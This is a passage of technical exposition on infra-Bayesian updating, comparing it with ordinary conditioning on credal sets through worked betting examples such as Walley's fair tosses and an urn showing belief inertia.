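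Before the first draw, however, a plan to decline has a lower expectation of 0, because the bag might contain almost no black marbles, while a plan to buy has one of about 0.57. The priors that make the first payment unlikely also make a second red likely, so the ticket works as insurance, which an agent that conditions each prior gives up.

Giving prior weights to several laws usually destroys rectangularity too, even when each law has it. An observation changes how much weight each law should get, and the size of the change depends on which distribution in each law's set produced the observation. An infra-Bayesian agent with several laws therefore needs the constants, though it could do without them if it had only one law.

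The constants also help with Walley's pair of fair tosses, where seeing the first toss widens the probability of heads on the second from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent planned to pay 0.45 for a ticket on the second toss whatever the first one showed, for a guaranteed expected gain of 0.05. After seeing heads, an agent that conditions will refuse the ticket. An infra-Bayesian agent will buy it, because it also counts what it would have gained or lost after tails. Buying still gives it a total expected gain of 0.05 under every distribution, whereas refusing could leave it with an expected loss of 0.225.

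However, the update depends on the agent's payoffs and plans as well as on the evidence. Two agents with the same credal set and the same observation can end up with different sets because they bet differently on outcomes that never happened. The updated set is generally no longer a credal set, so the agent cannot interpret it simply as a claim that the true distribution lies inside. Kosoy's interpretation in terms of guarantees still applies.

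Overcoming belief inertia takes more than a new update rule. After a thousand black draws from the urn with at most 25 red balls, an agent that conditions still gives black a lower probability of 0.75 and refuses to pay 0.80 for a ticket on black. An infra-Bayesian agent with only the same credal set and no other bets also refuses, because some distributions in the set would still make the purchase lose money. But the infra-Bayesian rule multiplies each possible loss by the probability that the distribution gave to the thousand draws, which leaves less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If the agent also holds a law that at most 10 balls are red, the ticket's guaranteed gain under that law, scaled the same way, is more than 10⁻⁴⁷. The agent then buys the ticket, even with a prior weight of one in a million on the second law.
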